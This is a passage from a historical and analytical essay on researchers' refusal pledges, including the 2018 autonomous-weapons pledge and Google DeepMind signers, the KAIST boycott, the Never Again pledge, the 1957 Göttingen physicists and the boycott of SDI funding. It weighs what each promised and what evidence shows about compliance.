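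He decided instead to earn Google's trust and be "at the table" when a safety question came up. Many people who stay in a compromised institution reason this way, and sometimes they are right. If every signer had left Google in April, only people who had never objected would have been left to decide what to sell the Pentagon next. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest shows that internal review could still stop a project, and Turner knew of one senior person who worked hard against the classified deal.

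Turner answers that the deal was the clearest test such influence will ever face, and that it produced no binding provision. An insider also has shares in the company, friends among its executives and a self-image tied to its success. Turner's argument about the results is persuasive, although nobody outside Google can know what it would have signed without Hassabis. The pledge restricts what signers do, however, and makes no exception for the good they may achieve by doing it. If staying at the company counts as support, a signer's influence there might justify breaking the pledge, but the signer would still have broken it.

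Dean has the best record of public opposition among Google's executives. In February 2026, hours after Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline, he posted against both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Telecomlive's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed with what Anthropic*. He also shared a seven-year-old open letter, probably the 2018 pledge given its age. In March he signed the court brief for Anthropic. He therefore still publicly supported what he had promised, and was willing to embarrass his employer.

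These acts are good evidence of what Dean believes but weaker evidence that he kept the pledge, because the pledge covers support in practice as well as in opinion. A person can campaign against a war while still supplying weapons for it. Dean's statements also concerned Anthropic's contract and the government's conduct, whereas Turner's charge concerns Google's.

Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, reasoning that a threat from someone so valuable would have won at least some binding terms. Turner may be right, but the inference assumes that Sundar Pichai would have yielded to Dean rather than to a government that had just blacklisted Anthropic. Dean might have pressed hard in private and still failed to get binding terms.

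Later events support both sides of this guess. On 5 August, 100 days after the contract, Google announced that Dean was leaving with three colleagues to found a company called Discovery Loop. Pichai had held several meetings to try to persuade them to stay, so Dean evidently had leverage. But he left anyway, and Google coped. Herzlich (2026) reported in *Google's Jeff Dean* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's technology chief, would lead the work on the next Gemini model, and that Google's parent company would supply Discovery Loop with computing capacity.

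Turner then added a note to *Why I left Google DeepMind* saying that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, though Turner accepted that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon. This is a generous reading, since Dean said the team wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. If working on Gemini under the contract was support, Dean gave it for about three months, and leaving for another reason doesn't undo that, but if it wasn't support, he had no breach to remedy. Because he left, the dispute about him covers a limited period, while the dispute about Hassabis, who became chairman and chief scientist in the same reshuffle, continues.

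### Why ordinary signers leave so little trace

The evidence about famous signatories consists mostly of what their companies signed, and there is usually not even that much evidence about the other five thousand or so.

Refusals tend to be private. When an engineer asks for a different project and a manager agrees, neither has a reason to publish the conversation. Many signatories will have kept the pledge without refusing anything, by ignoring a recruiter's message or never applying to a drone maker. This leaves no record, and it may be the most common way of keeping the pledge.

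Breaches are also hidden. An engineer who writes targeting software for a classified programme generally can't describe it to outsiders, and an online profile that reads "senior engineer, autonomy" could describe work on missiles or on tractors. Researchers who improve a general-purpose model may not know whether they have contributed to a weapon.

Resignations are easier to see, but they don't measure compliance with the pledge, because people who never signed it can resign over a contract and signatories can resign for unrelated reasons. In October, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had left Google over its military contracts, following Turner and Mayrhofer. Days later, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cited a BBC report that other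 DeepMind staff had left or were preparing to.

A researcher could get better evidence by matching the signers' names with employment histories and counting how many went to work for arms manufacturers. This count would miss signers who broke the pledge at general-purpose AI companies, and it would wrongly include those who did harmless work at arms manufacturers. An anonymous survey could ask signers whether anyone had offered them work the pledge forbids and how they responded, though those who accepted would probably be the least willing to reply.

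Neither method would show that the pledge had changed anyone's behaviour. Most people who sign a promise not to build lethal autonomous weapons already didn't want to build them, so they would probably have kept to it without signing. Finding an effect would require comparing signers with researchers who held the same views and had the same job offers but did not sign.

The overall compliance rate would also be misleading, even if someone could establish it. Suppose 100 of 5,000 signers were offered such work and half of them accepted. The compliance rate would be 99%, although half of the signers who were offered the work had broken the pledge.

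## Two narrower promises: the KAIST boycott and the Never Again pledge

The 2018 pledge covers a kind of weapon that anyone might build anywhere, which is one reason outsiders can't tell how many signers kept it. Two other promises were narrower, so it is easier to see what followed. In April 2018 a group of AI professors said they would stop working with one South Korean university, KAIST. In December 2016 American technology workers signed the Never Again pledge, promising not to build one kind of database.

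### The boycott of KAIST

On 20 February 2018 KAIST opened a research centre with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, reported that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part. A Hanwha official listed four projects the company hoped to finish by the end of the year: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and a technique for tracking objects.

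Toby Walsh and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots each wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, but as far as Stuart Russell knew, neither got a reply. Russell told Hsu (*Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*) that Walsh waited two weeks and then asked colleagues to join a boycott. Walsh announced the boycott on 4 April, five days before a UN meeting on autonomous weapons.

The organisers counted 56 signers in 30 countries, although the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) has 57 names. All signed as professors. Canada, Italy, Britain and the United States had four signers each, mainland China had one and South Korea had none. Five of the signers (Walsh, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Bart Selman and Jürgen Schmidhuber) are also among the first fifteen names on the 2018 pledge.

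The professors said they would not visit KAIST, host anyone from it or contribute to any research project that involved it. The boycott covered the whole university, which had about 60 professors working on AI, not just the new centre. They would end the boycott once Shin gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They did not define that phrase, nor did they ask KAIST to cancel the contract, publish a list of projects or let an outsider look at the work.

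KAIST replied within hours, according to the Taipei Times (2018). In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), Shin said that the threat saddened him and that KAIST had no intention of working on lethal autonomous weapons. The professors' condition concerned only the centre, but he promised that KAIST as a whole would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

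Walsh at first held back, saying that KAIST had not answered some of his questions. He had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reports that the signers called off the boycott on Monday 9 April. The boycott had lasted five days, including a weekend, so probably few signers had to cancel anything.

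### What KAIST did next

There is no known evidence that KAIST dropped a project. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) reports that the day after the boycott began, the university said it would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defence research. KAIST did change how it talked about the work, removing the news of the centre's opening from its website and beginning to call Hanwha Systems an "IT firm".

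Shin's account of the centre also differed from the Hanwha official's. Shin mentioned logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, but not the command system or object tracking, the two tasks closest to choosing and attacking a target. He may have been summarising, but a sceptical signer would have wanted to hear more about those two tasks.

Another possibility is that KAIST had no autonomous weapons project to drop. When the organisers ended the boycott, they cited reports that the university was developing weapons "which would search for and eliminate targets without human control". In Jun's article, those words describe AI weapons in general. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) linked the centre to armed quadcopters, citing Korean reports, but these too appear in Jun's article only as a general example. None of the four tasks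 is itself a weapon, and a training system is far from being one. KAIST and Hanwha were partly to blame for the confusion because, by Park's account, they had written in their own press release about competing to develop autonomous arms.

The professors got the assurance they had asked for. Russell told Hsu that this was the best they could hope for "short of repudiating the contract itself". He added that many signers thought somebody would have to monitor KAIST to see whether it honoured the declaration. Two years later, Beck, Beenes and Kayser (2020), in *Conflicted intelligence*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, cited the case as proof that scientists can help to prevent such weapons, but the only result they report is KAIST's public reassurance.

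The centre's later history is unclear. KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence* dates the agreement with Hanwha to October 2017 and has no further entry about the centre up to the end of 2021. It has many entries about other military work. KAIST signed an agreement with the South Korean navy in May 2018, six weeks after the boycott ended, and opened an AI centre with the army in March 2019. That year KAIST also won a separate seven-year project to run a research centre for defence AI.

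The university also kept its ties with Hanwha. Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration* describes an August 2020 agreement under which the company would support research at KAIST's graduate school of AI for three years and give its students preference for internships and jobs. None of this broke Shin's promise, and Walsh himself had said that AI had legitimate military uses, such as clearing minefields.

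A project that Hanwha announced in June 2020 is a harder case. South Korea's Agency for Defense Development was leading a programme to make groups of unmanned boats work together, and Hanwha Systems, KAIST and others were taking part. It had a budget of 19 billion won (about $16 million) and would run through 2024, according to Kim in *Hanwha Systems launches USV teaming technology development*. The developers wanted AI that could eventually match human performance in "situational awareness and mission engagement". Lee, in *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of 'Swarm Unmanned Surface Vehicle Technology'*, described boats that could carry out combat missions about as well as people. The boats' tasks were to include searching for mines, but also stopping intruding forces and opposing hovercraft landings, according to Shephard Media's *South Korea explores potential of clustered USVs*.

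A boat that fires on a hovercraft full of soldiers is a lethal autonomous weapon if it decides to attack by itself, but not if an officer has to approve each attack. It isn't clear from the published descriptions which of these the programme was aiming for, or what KAIST contributed, so they don't show a breach. But Shin had promised that no part of KAIST would work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and someone could have asked about this project. If any of the 2018 signers did, they don't seem to have published the answer.

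### What the Never Again signers promised

The American Civil Liberties Union traces the Never Again pledge to an evening in late November 2016, soon after Donald Trump's election, when a group of technology workers met at the San Francisco offices of the payments company Stripe. Trump had said during his campaign that he would create a database of Muslims, and the people at the meeting worked for the kind of company that could build one. Leigh Honeywell, then a security manager at the messaging company Slack, drafted the pledge with the software engineer Ka-Ping Yee and others. They published it on 13 December, the day before executives of Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and other companies met the president-elect at Trump Tower.

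Honeywell stressed to Digital.NYC that this was not a petition, a form she regards as begging. It is a refusal pledge, and a much more specific one than the pledge on autonomous weapons. The signers undertook to:

- refuse to help create databases of identifying information that the US government would use to target people by race, religion or national origin
- press their own organisations to collect and keep less data that would make such targeting easier, to destroy dangerous datasets responsibly, to encrypt more and to insist on proper legal process
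- try to correct any misuse of data that they considered illegal or unethical, working with colleagues and managers, and speak out publicly or blow the whistle if that failed
- resign if they had no authority to stop the misuse and their organisation forced them to take part in it

The duty to resign applies only to people whose employer makes them do the work, so an engineer who objects and gets a transfer to another team can stay. That engineer would still have to speak out if the misuse continued. A signer who followed the steps in order would make a good deal of trouble before leaving, and a company would probably find trouble from several people at once harder to ignore than one quiet departure.

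The organisers checked signers' identities more carefully than those of the 2018 pledge did. According to the instructions on neveragain.tech, people signed by submitting a file through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, or by emailing proof of identity, such as a LinkedIn profile. Volunteers checked each submission. The pledge had about 60 names when it appeared, and Etehad counted some 590 by the next day, from firms that included Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Palantir. After a week it had more than 2,500. The organisers then stopped publishing new names because the checking was starting to burn out the volunteers, according to neveragain.tech's *Where to go from here*. The final count was 2,843, according to Fast Company's *Tech Workers Revolt!* (2018).

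Nobody had the job of checking what signers did afterwards. In neveragain.tech's *About the pledge organizers*, the founders argue that people are more likely to carry out a private decision once they have announced it publicly, and they call the signature a request for peers to hold the signer to account. They also warn that signers might lose their jobs or face government persecution, and they ask supporters not to pressure anyone to sign.

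### The registry that never came

No government registry of Muslims seems to have followed, though the fear of one had some basis. From 2002 the United States required certain foreigners to register with the government and be fingerprinted, photographed and interviewed. A photograph caption in The Christian Science Monitor's *True menace or straw man* calls this scheme a "Muslim registry program", and experts told the newspaper that a new policy might well be constitutional, depending on its details. The scheme had been largely dormant since 2011, and the outgoing Obama administration removed its remaining rules ten days after the pledge appeared.

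Apple, Google and Uber all said within days that they would not help build a registry, and the ACLU concluded from this that the activism had worked. The ACLU was not a neutral judge, because Honeywell had joined its staff by the time it published this conclusion. The companies were also under pressure from the wider public, and they gave up little by refusing a project that nobody had offered them. But the timing suggests that the pledge helped get the companies to state their positions publicly, and a government planning such a database would have noticed those statements.

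The lack of refusals doesn't prove that the pledge failed. If it helped deter the government, signers would never have had a registry to refuse. They also wouldn't have had one if the administration had lost interest for other reasons, and the public record doesn't show which happened.

### Immigration enforcement as the real test

While the registry stayed hypothetical, technology companies were selling data systems to the agencies that find and deport immigrants, chiefly Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Nation's *How Tech Workers Are Fighting Back Against Collusion With ICE* lists Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Motorola among the firms with large contracts for the agency's surveillance and data-gathering. Palantir, the best-known supplier, already provided ICE's case-management software when the pledge appeared, and in 2025 it took on ImmigrationOS, a new system to help the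 agency choose and track people for deportation.

The pledge covers work on ImmigrationOS more clearly in its opening declaration than in its specific duty. The duty concerns databases for targeting people by race, religion or national origin. A company lawyer could argue that a deportation system is different because it sorts people by legal status, even though everyone it is meant to find is a foreigner. But in the declaration the signers say that they "refuse to facilitate mass deportations", with no mention of databases or religion, which makes it hard for someone who builds ImmigrationOS to claim that the pledge doesn't apply.

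The pledge is harder to apply to less direct help, because "facilitate" is as open to interpretation as "support" in the pledge on autonomous weapons. ICE also needs email, payroll and file storage, and the signers had not said whether supplying these counted as facilitating.

Technology workers repeatedly protested against these contracts. In June 2018, Microsoft employees asked their chief executive to cancel all the company's contracts with ICE, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In tech worker dissent, signs of a broader shift*. In August 2019, hundreds of Google employees urged the company not to bid for a cloud contract with Customs and Border Protection, according to Fortune's *Google Employees Call For Pledge Not to Work With ICE* (2019). The pledge in that headline was one the workers wanted Google to make.

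A new wave of protest by tech workers began in January 2026, after ICE agents shot Renée Good, an American citizen, in Minneapolis. LeadDev's *Meet the tech workers taking a stand against ICE* (2026) reports that more than 450 workers from companies including Google, Amazon, Meta, Salesforce and OpenAI signed a letter to their chief executives. It asked them to call the White House, demand that ICE leave American cities and end their companies' contracts with it. By late February, more than a thousand people at Google and more than a thousand at Salesforce had signed separate letters. Tech Workers Coalition's *Corporate targets for tech worker activism against ICE* (2026) compares these efforts to the campaigns of Trump's first term, which used the slogans "Tech Won't Build It" and "No Tech for ICE". Alexander Turner's dispute with Google also began during this wave. In *Why I left Google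 DeepMind*, Turner describes looking into technology companies' work for the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, after the death of Alex Pretti, also in Minneapolis. He concluded that Microsoft and Amazon were more deeply involved than Google.

All of these texts are open letters, although Santa Cruz Works' *ICEout.tech* calls the January one a pledge. Unlike most of the 2016 signers, workers a decade after Never Again were objecting to existing contracts, but they promised less about their own conduct. Perhaps they had become more afraid of losing their jobs. LeadDev described employee power in early 2026 as "at a low ebb". They may also have reasoned that one engineer's refusal wouldn't end a contract, but a chief executive could.

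### Looking for signers who acted

It is hard to find anyone who publicly refused a task or resigned and gave the Never Again pledge as the reason. Digital.NYC connects the pledge with the engineers who left Google in 2018 over Project Maven and over a censored search engine for China, but it doesn't report that any of them had signed. Neither project was a database for targeting people in the United States. At most, those engineers took the pledge's last step, resignation, for their own reasons.

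The evidence that the pledge led to organising is better, though still circumstantial. Its founders urged signers to find one another at work and hold their companies to account together. Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer who gave advice and technical help with the pledge, later became a leader of worker protest at the company, though she might have done so anyway. A list of several thousand colleagues with confirmed names and employers is also useful to anyone starting a campaign, and the protests of 2018 began little more than a year after the list closed.

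Palantir's signers would make the most interesting test of the pledge because, unlike most of the others, they faced a real choice soon after signing: their company was already selling software to ICE. It is not publicly known whether they asked for other work, left, or decided that their jobs had nothing to do with the pledge.

### A named university and an unnamed project

The boycott was easy to carry out and to end. Every professor knew which institution it concerned and whether they were visiting it. They could act without an employer's permission, and doing so meant missing a conference or losing a collaborator. One man at KAIST could meet the boycott's condition by making a statement. Few disputes about military technology are this simple, so it isn't surprising that this one ended in five days.

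The promise was also easy for KAIST to make, because the signers had asked only for a statement. They could have asked for a yearly list of the centre's projects, or for an outside researcher to review the work on object tracking. KAIST might well have refused, since Hanwha would have had secrets to protect, and the boycott would then have dragged on with a less certain result. Instead, the professors gave up their leverage in exchange for a promise they could not check. They could have threatened another boycott in 2020, but only if somebody had been monitoring KAIST and had persuaded fifty busy people that a project on unmanned boats justified it.

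The Never Again signers asked much more of themselves than the KAIST boycotters did, including putting their jobs at stake, but they had no particular institution to confront and no date on which anything would be decided. To keep the pledge, they had to recognise a forbidden project when it came. Yee had told Fast Company that a database was "a necessary component of that particular evil", which is true, but nearly everything else that software companies make also uses databases. A government that wants to find people to deport can buy case-management software, cloud storage and data analysis under separate contracts over many years, and none of them has to use the name that alarmed people in 2016.

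A signer could still have decided that ImmigrationOS called for action. But each would have had to decide that alone, nine years after signing, when the pledge had long been closed to new signatures and no one was responsible for saying which contracts it covered. The professors didn't have this problem because their letter named KAIST. If Never Again's organisers had kept a public list of contracts they thought the pledge covered, signers could at least have debated specific cases. But someone would have had to maintain that list, and the volunteers were worn out after a week of checking names.

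## Physicists who refused weapons work in 1957 and 1985

Two earlier refusal pledges by physicists were much easier to apply than the Never Again pledge. In 1957 eighteen West German scientists said they would not work on atomic weapons, and from 1985 thousands of American academics refused money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defence research programme that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. Physicists would probably know if they were working on an atomic weapon or applying for an SDI grant.

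### What the West German government wanted

Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, had promised the country's allies in the mid-1950s that it would not make atomic weapons on its own territory. His promise left open whether its new army, the Bundeswehr, could get them from an ally or build them abroad with a partner. In July 1956 news broke of an American plan to cut troops sharply, especially in Europe, and rely more on nuclear deterrence. Franz Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic affairs, already wanted a smaller Bundeswehr with tactical nuclear weapons, for battlefield use. He became defence minister that October, and Adenauer soon called for the same.

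Many of West Germany's leading nuclear physicists knew Strauss from serving on a working group that advised the government on nuclear research. Over wine after the group's meetings, he had let them see that he wanted atomic weapons for the country. Some of them feared that the reactor centre planned for Karlsruhe would be used for this purpose.

On 19 November 1956 they wrote to Strauss from Werner Heisenberg's house in Göttingen. In the passage that Kollert (2000) reproduces, they told him that none of them would be prepared to work on German atomic weapons. Their refusal did not depend on his answer, but they offered to keep the letter confidential if he gave them a binding assurance that their worries were groundless. If this government or a later one meant to buy or make such weapons, they said, they would have to speak out.

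Strauss met the physicists in January 1957 and berated them, threatening them with the law on treason. He then told them that the government also rejected atomic weapons under purely national control. But he expected the Americans to leave Europe one day, and he wanted NATO's European members to have a nuclear force that could match the Soviet one. Several physicists thought they had now done enough. On 5 April, Adenauer told the press that tactical atomic weapons were merely a development of artillery and that the Bundeswehr must have them too.

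### The declaration and the government's answer

The physicists published their declaration a week later, on 12 April. The eighteen signers included Heisenberg, Max Born, Otto Hahn (who had discovered nuclear fission) and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who wrote most of the text. They used much of it to explain to the chancellor what nuclear weapons could do. Each tactical bomb or shell had about the same effect as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, they wrote, and hydrogen bombs could probably already wipe out the West German population. They thought a small country would protect itself best by giving up every kind of atomic weapon.

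The signers' refusal takes up one sentence, which states in the University of Göttingen's English version, *The Manifesto*, that none of them "would be willing to work on the production" of nuclear weapons, or on testing or using them. They added that they wanted to continue working on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Like the signers of the 2018 pledge, they combined an appeal to a government with a promise about their own work, and readers paid more attention to the appeal. The Spectator (1957), a British weekly, wrote that they had merely "dropped a hint" that they would not help build a German bomb.

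Adenauer replied the same day that whether a small country should renounce atomic weapons was a question of foreign and military policy and had nothing to do with scientific knowledge. He had a point, because physicists can say what a bomb would do to a town but have no special knowledge of whether the Soviet Union would be more likely to attack a country without one. But his objection doesn't apply to their refusal, because people don't need expertise in foreign policy to decide what they will work on.

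Strauss called the declaration a reckless experiment but said the government had done nothing to prepare for making atomic weapons. Adenauer faced an election in September and wanted to end the quarrel quickly. On 17 April he met five of the signers, and the two sides issued a joint statement supporting general disarmament under international controls. The government said in the statement that it would continue to make no atomic weapons of its own and therefore had no reason to ask German scientists to help develop them.

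Within five days, the physicists had a public assurance close to the one they had asked for privately. But it covered only making weapons, which Adenauer had already renounced on West German soil, and he could still accept weapons from the United States.

### How far the declaration changed policy

In *Protest der Physiker*, a study of the declaration, the German political scientist Lorenz (2011) doubts that it affected the government's conduct for more than a few months, if at all. He calls it a clear exaggeration to credit the eighteen with keeping West Germany from becoming a nuclear power, as anniversary tributes often do.

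The events after April 1957 largely support him. Adenauer soon went to Washington to press his claim to atomic weapons for the Bundeswehr. West Germany continued secret talks with France and Italy about making bombs together until Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958 and ended them. In March 1958 the governing parties passed a resolution in parliament to equip the armed forces with "the most modern weapons", which opened the way to nuclear ones. By 1963 the Bundeswehr had launchers for short-range nuclear missiles. The warheads were American, and both governments had to agree before they could be fired. This was much of what Adenauer and Strauss had wanted. Lorenz says West Germany did not get its own bomb because its allies, above all the United States, would not permit one.

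The signers were satisfied with the result. Weizsäcker later said they had aimed to create an atmosphere in which nobody could seriously consider a national nuclear force. It is hard to show that they failed, because the allies opposed such a force and nobody can know what a West German government would have done if it had been free to decide.

Lorenz credits the declaration with starting a public argument. The declaration was on the front pages of the West German papers on 13 April, and most commentators welcomed it. The Social Democrats and the Free Democrats both campaigned that summer against atomic weapons for the Bundeswehr. Adenauer's party and its Bavarian ally still won 50.2% of the vote. The following spring, about 300,000 people attended rallies against atomic weapons in four cities.

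The physicists were responding in 1957 to a chancellor who had just compared atomic bombs to artillery, which may help explain this attention. Their fame is not a full explanation, because some of them had signed a similar appeal in 1955, the Mainau Declaration, and by Lorenz's account it had almost no effect.

Nobody ever tested the refusal. Weizsäcker and two other signers had to explain publicly that the government had not asked them to build anything and that they were thinking of the future. If Bonn had tried to build its own bomb, their refusal might have been a serious obstacle. There can't have been many people to replace them, since the Allies had banned applied nuclear research in Germany after the war and work on reactors had begun only in 1955. But the Bundeswehr got access to warheads that Americans had already built, so German physicists could not obstruct this by refusing to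 help.

The eighteen reaffirmed their declaration at a physics meeting in September 1957, but they agreed on little else about defence and never issued another joint statement on a new subject. Weizsäcker tried twice to get one, on civil defence in 1958 and on security policy in 1961. Born wanted them all to join the new movement against atomic weapons, but Hahn, president of the Max Planck Society, West Germany's leading research organisation, did not want to associate the society with a campaign in which the Social Democrats had so much influence.

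### The pledge against "Star Wars" money

The American pledge began in response to a recruiting drive. In 1984 the SDI Organization, the part of the Pentagon that ran the programme, opened an office to involve universities and small businesses in its research. The office began recruiting academics vigorously in the spring of 1985 and received about 3,000 inquiries. It then told prospective researchers that the academic world had responded with overwhelming enthusiasm.

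Many physicists had no enthusiasm for SDI. At Cornell University, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, started a campaign in May against taking SDI grants and began circulating a petition among the faculty in mid-June. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another petition at the University of Illinois. The campaigners later merged the two petitions into a national pledge.

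Physics Today printed an early version of the pledge. The signers argued that SDI and its political acceptance "depend crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers", and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In a later version, reproduced on the American Physical Society's website, they added that anyone who took part would lend their institution's name to a programme of "dubious scientific validity" when it was seeking prestigious universities to help win votes in Congress. They hoped to persuade Congress and the public to reject SDI.

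The signers were therefore withholding their endorsement as much as their labour. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that every application for SDI money would give Congress an "implicit scientific endorsement" of what he called Reagan's dangerous fantasy, even if the applicant attached disclaimers. On this view, the pledge could work even if the SDI office found someone else for every project, as long as Congress noticed who had refused.

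The organisers also avoided arguments over definitions by naming a source of money instead of a type of weapon. Signers only had to check who was paying, without deciding whether a new laser or sensor counted as part of a missile shield. But a signer could do the same experiment with a Navy grant and publish the results, which SDI's engineers could then read.

Some opponents at Cornell at first wanted to ban SDI research from the campus. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, believed they dropped the idea because they saw that political tests for research would be an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent. Cornell instead required its applicants to tell the SDI office that the university did not allow classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity.

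### Who signed

The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported in October that the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses and that a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Later in 1986 the totals reached about 3,850 faculty and senior researchers and 2,850 students and junior researchers. Several Nobel laureates signed, including Steven Weinberg and Philip Anderson.

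The share of a department that signed is more informative than these totals because it also shows how many did not sign. Physics Today gave the figure for Illinois, and The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985), a Reuters report in a New Zealand newspaper, gave those for Princeton. The organisers provided the figure for twenty leading departments, which appeared in a newspaper article quoted alongside UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985).

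| Group | Signed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, physics faculty | 53 of 73 (73%) | September 1985 |
| Princeton, physics faculty and senior researchers | 42 of 56 (75%) | October 1985 |
| Princeton, mathematics faculty | 25 of 42 (60%) | October 1985 |
| Harvard, physicists | About a third | October 1985 |
| Twenty top-ranked physics departments together | Nearly 60% | October 1986 |

These figures are remarkable for a promise to turn down money, and a poll from the same period makes them more surprising. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for telephone interviews with 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, and opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%. But they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%, and basic research was what the SDI office said it wanted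 from universities. The sponsor's opposition to SDI can hardly explain that last result. Perhaps the leading departments were more hostile to the programme than the profession as a whole. Physicists could also consistently think the government should pay for some research on missile defence and want no part in it themselves.

Engineers were less willing to sign. Physics Today found that the Illinois petition had gained less support among them than Cornell's had. Even at Cornell, the director of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. The most interested worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, which had uses in a missile shield.

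This was a serious weakness for a boycott meant to deprive SDI of labour. Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of the programme, told Physics Today that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed, and that very little SDI research was basic research. He had an interest in playing down the pledge, but he was probably right about both. A theorist such as Weinberg was never likely to design an interceptor, so Congress could learn a good deal about scientific opinion from his signature, but the programme lost very little because of it.

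### What happened to the money

SDI spending at universities rose steeply while the signatures were coming in. Robert Krinsky, who worked for a disarmament group, gave the figures in *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the left-wing magazine *Science for the People*. In constant 1982 dollars, universities received $24 million in 1985, $133.4 million in 1986 and $101.3 million in 1987. The 1987 total was about a quarter lower than the year before but still more than four times the 1985 total.

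The boycott evidently did not prevent the SDI office from finding people to fund. It might have limited the increase or lowered the quality of the applicants, but we can't tell from the totals. We also can't tell from them why spending fell in 1987, since either a smaller budget or a shortage of willing scientists could have caused the drop. Three thousand people inquired in 1985, so even if half of them had later changed their minds, the office would still have had 1,500 candidates.

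Some of those who accepted SDI money did not think of themselves as working on missile defence. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, saw SDI as a way to pay for his research on growing semiconductor crystals. The crystals would have been the same whoever paid for them, but Krinsky notes that the Pentagon classed all of this office's spending at universities as advanced development, a category well beyond basic research. Mermin worried about this difference in description, because a recipient who thinks of the grant as money for crystals doesn't control how officials present it to Congress.

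No signer is well known to have taken SDI money, but this is weak evidence that everyone kept the promise, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of the signatures with the grants. Such a comparison would be possible, since a grant has a named recipient and funder.

Keeping the promise could cost physicists research money. A Princeton professor who helped to organise the petition told Reuters that refusing "probably will hurt" individual researchers, and a colleague added that other research money was getting tight. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* quotes Robert Park, the American Physical Society's director of public affairs, as saying that the Pentagon controlled 73% of federal spending on research and development. Donald Hicks, the Pentagon official nominated to oversee research, had told senators in July 1985 that he was not keen to fund anyone "outspoken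 in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". Physicists who signed might therefore risk losing other military grants as well as giving up SDI money.

Younger physicists had fewer ways to avoid military money. Some new graduates told the American Institute of Physics that they were struggling to find work because they did not want defence jobs. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in April 1986, Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist, proposed a gradual worldwide strike by physicists against everything that contributed to the arms race. The audience received this with what Physics Today called "more-or-less friendly tolerance". One of the session's organisers thought it ridiculous to stop teaching physics because people could misuse it. Few of the thousands of physicists who had been willing to give up one source of money seem to have wanted to give up every kind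 of work that might help an army.

### The objection from academic freedom

In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, a February 1987 article in The Scientist, a newspaper for researchers, Jack Ruina worried that when three-quarters of a department had signed a pledge, the rest might feel some pressure to join. He had deep misgivings about SDI himself. He noted that most campaigners were not asking universities to take a political position, as they might have in the 1960s, but he objected that they were asking their colleagues to take one. He thought it healthy for academics to depend on one another's judgement of the merit of their work, but harmful for them to also judge whether the work serves a just cause.

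He had identified a real danger, especially for people without a permanent job. An assistant professor who wanted an SDI grant might well hesitate if most of the colleagues who would vote on tenure had publicly called the programme dangerous, even if none of them made any threats. But there is little sign that this happened often. Ballantyne, who had no obvious reason to protect the campaigners, saw no real threat at Cornell to scientists who wanted to do SDI work.

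Siekevitz, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, replied that the other side applied political pressure too. An administration and Congress decide how research money is spent, he wrote, and scientists should be free to resist that pressure and to tell other scientists that they are doing so. This seems right, and Hicks's remark to the senators is a good example of that pressure. A rule that let officials favour their supporters but forbade professors to urge one another to refuse would not protect anyone's freedom.

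Philip Siekevitz's other argument is weaker. He agreed with Ruina that organised resistance harms academic life, but thought the harm trivial compared with an arms race that might end in "the obliteration of universities". SDI's supporters also believed they were preventing a nuclear war, so they could have used the same reasoning to pressure colleagues who refused. The better defence of the pledge is that it left the decision to each individual. Its organisers urged others to join, which is ordinary persuasion, and the Cornell campaigners had dropped the idea of a ban that would have taken the choice away.

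### The laboratory scientists' letter

Scientists in industrial and government laboratories wrote an open letter to Congress instead. Fourteen of them circulated it for signatures in March 1986. They included the computer scientists John Backus, who invented the programming language FORTRAN, and Kenneth Thompson, who co-wrote the Unix operating system. Philip Anderson, who had signed the university pledge at Princeton, sponsored the letter as a retired member of Bell Laboratories.

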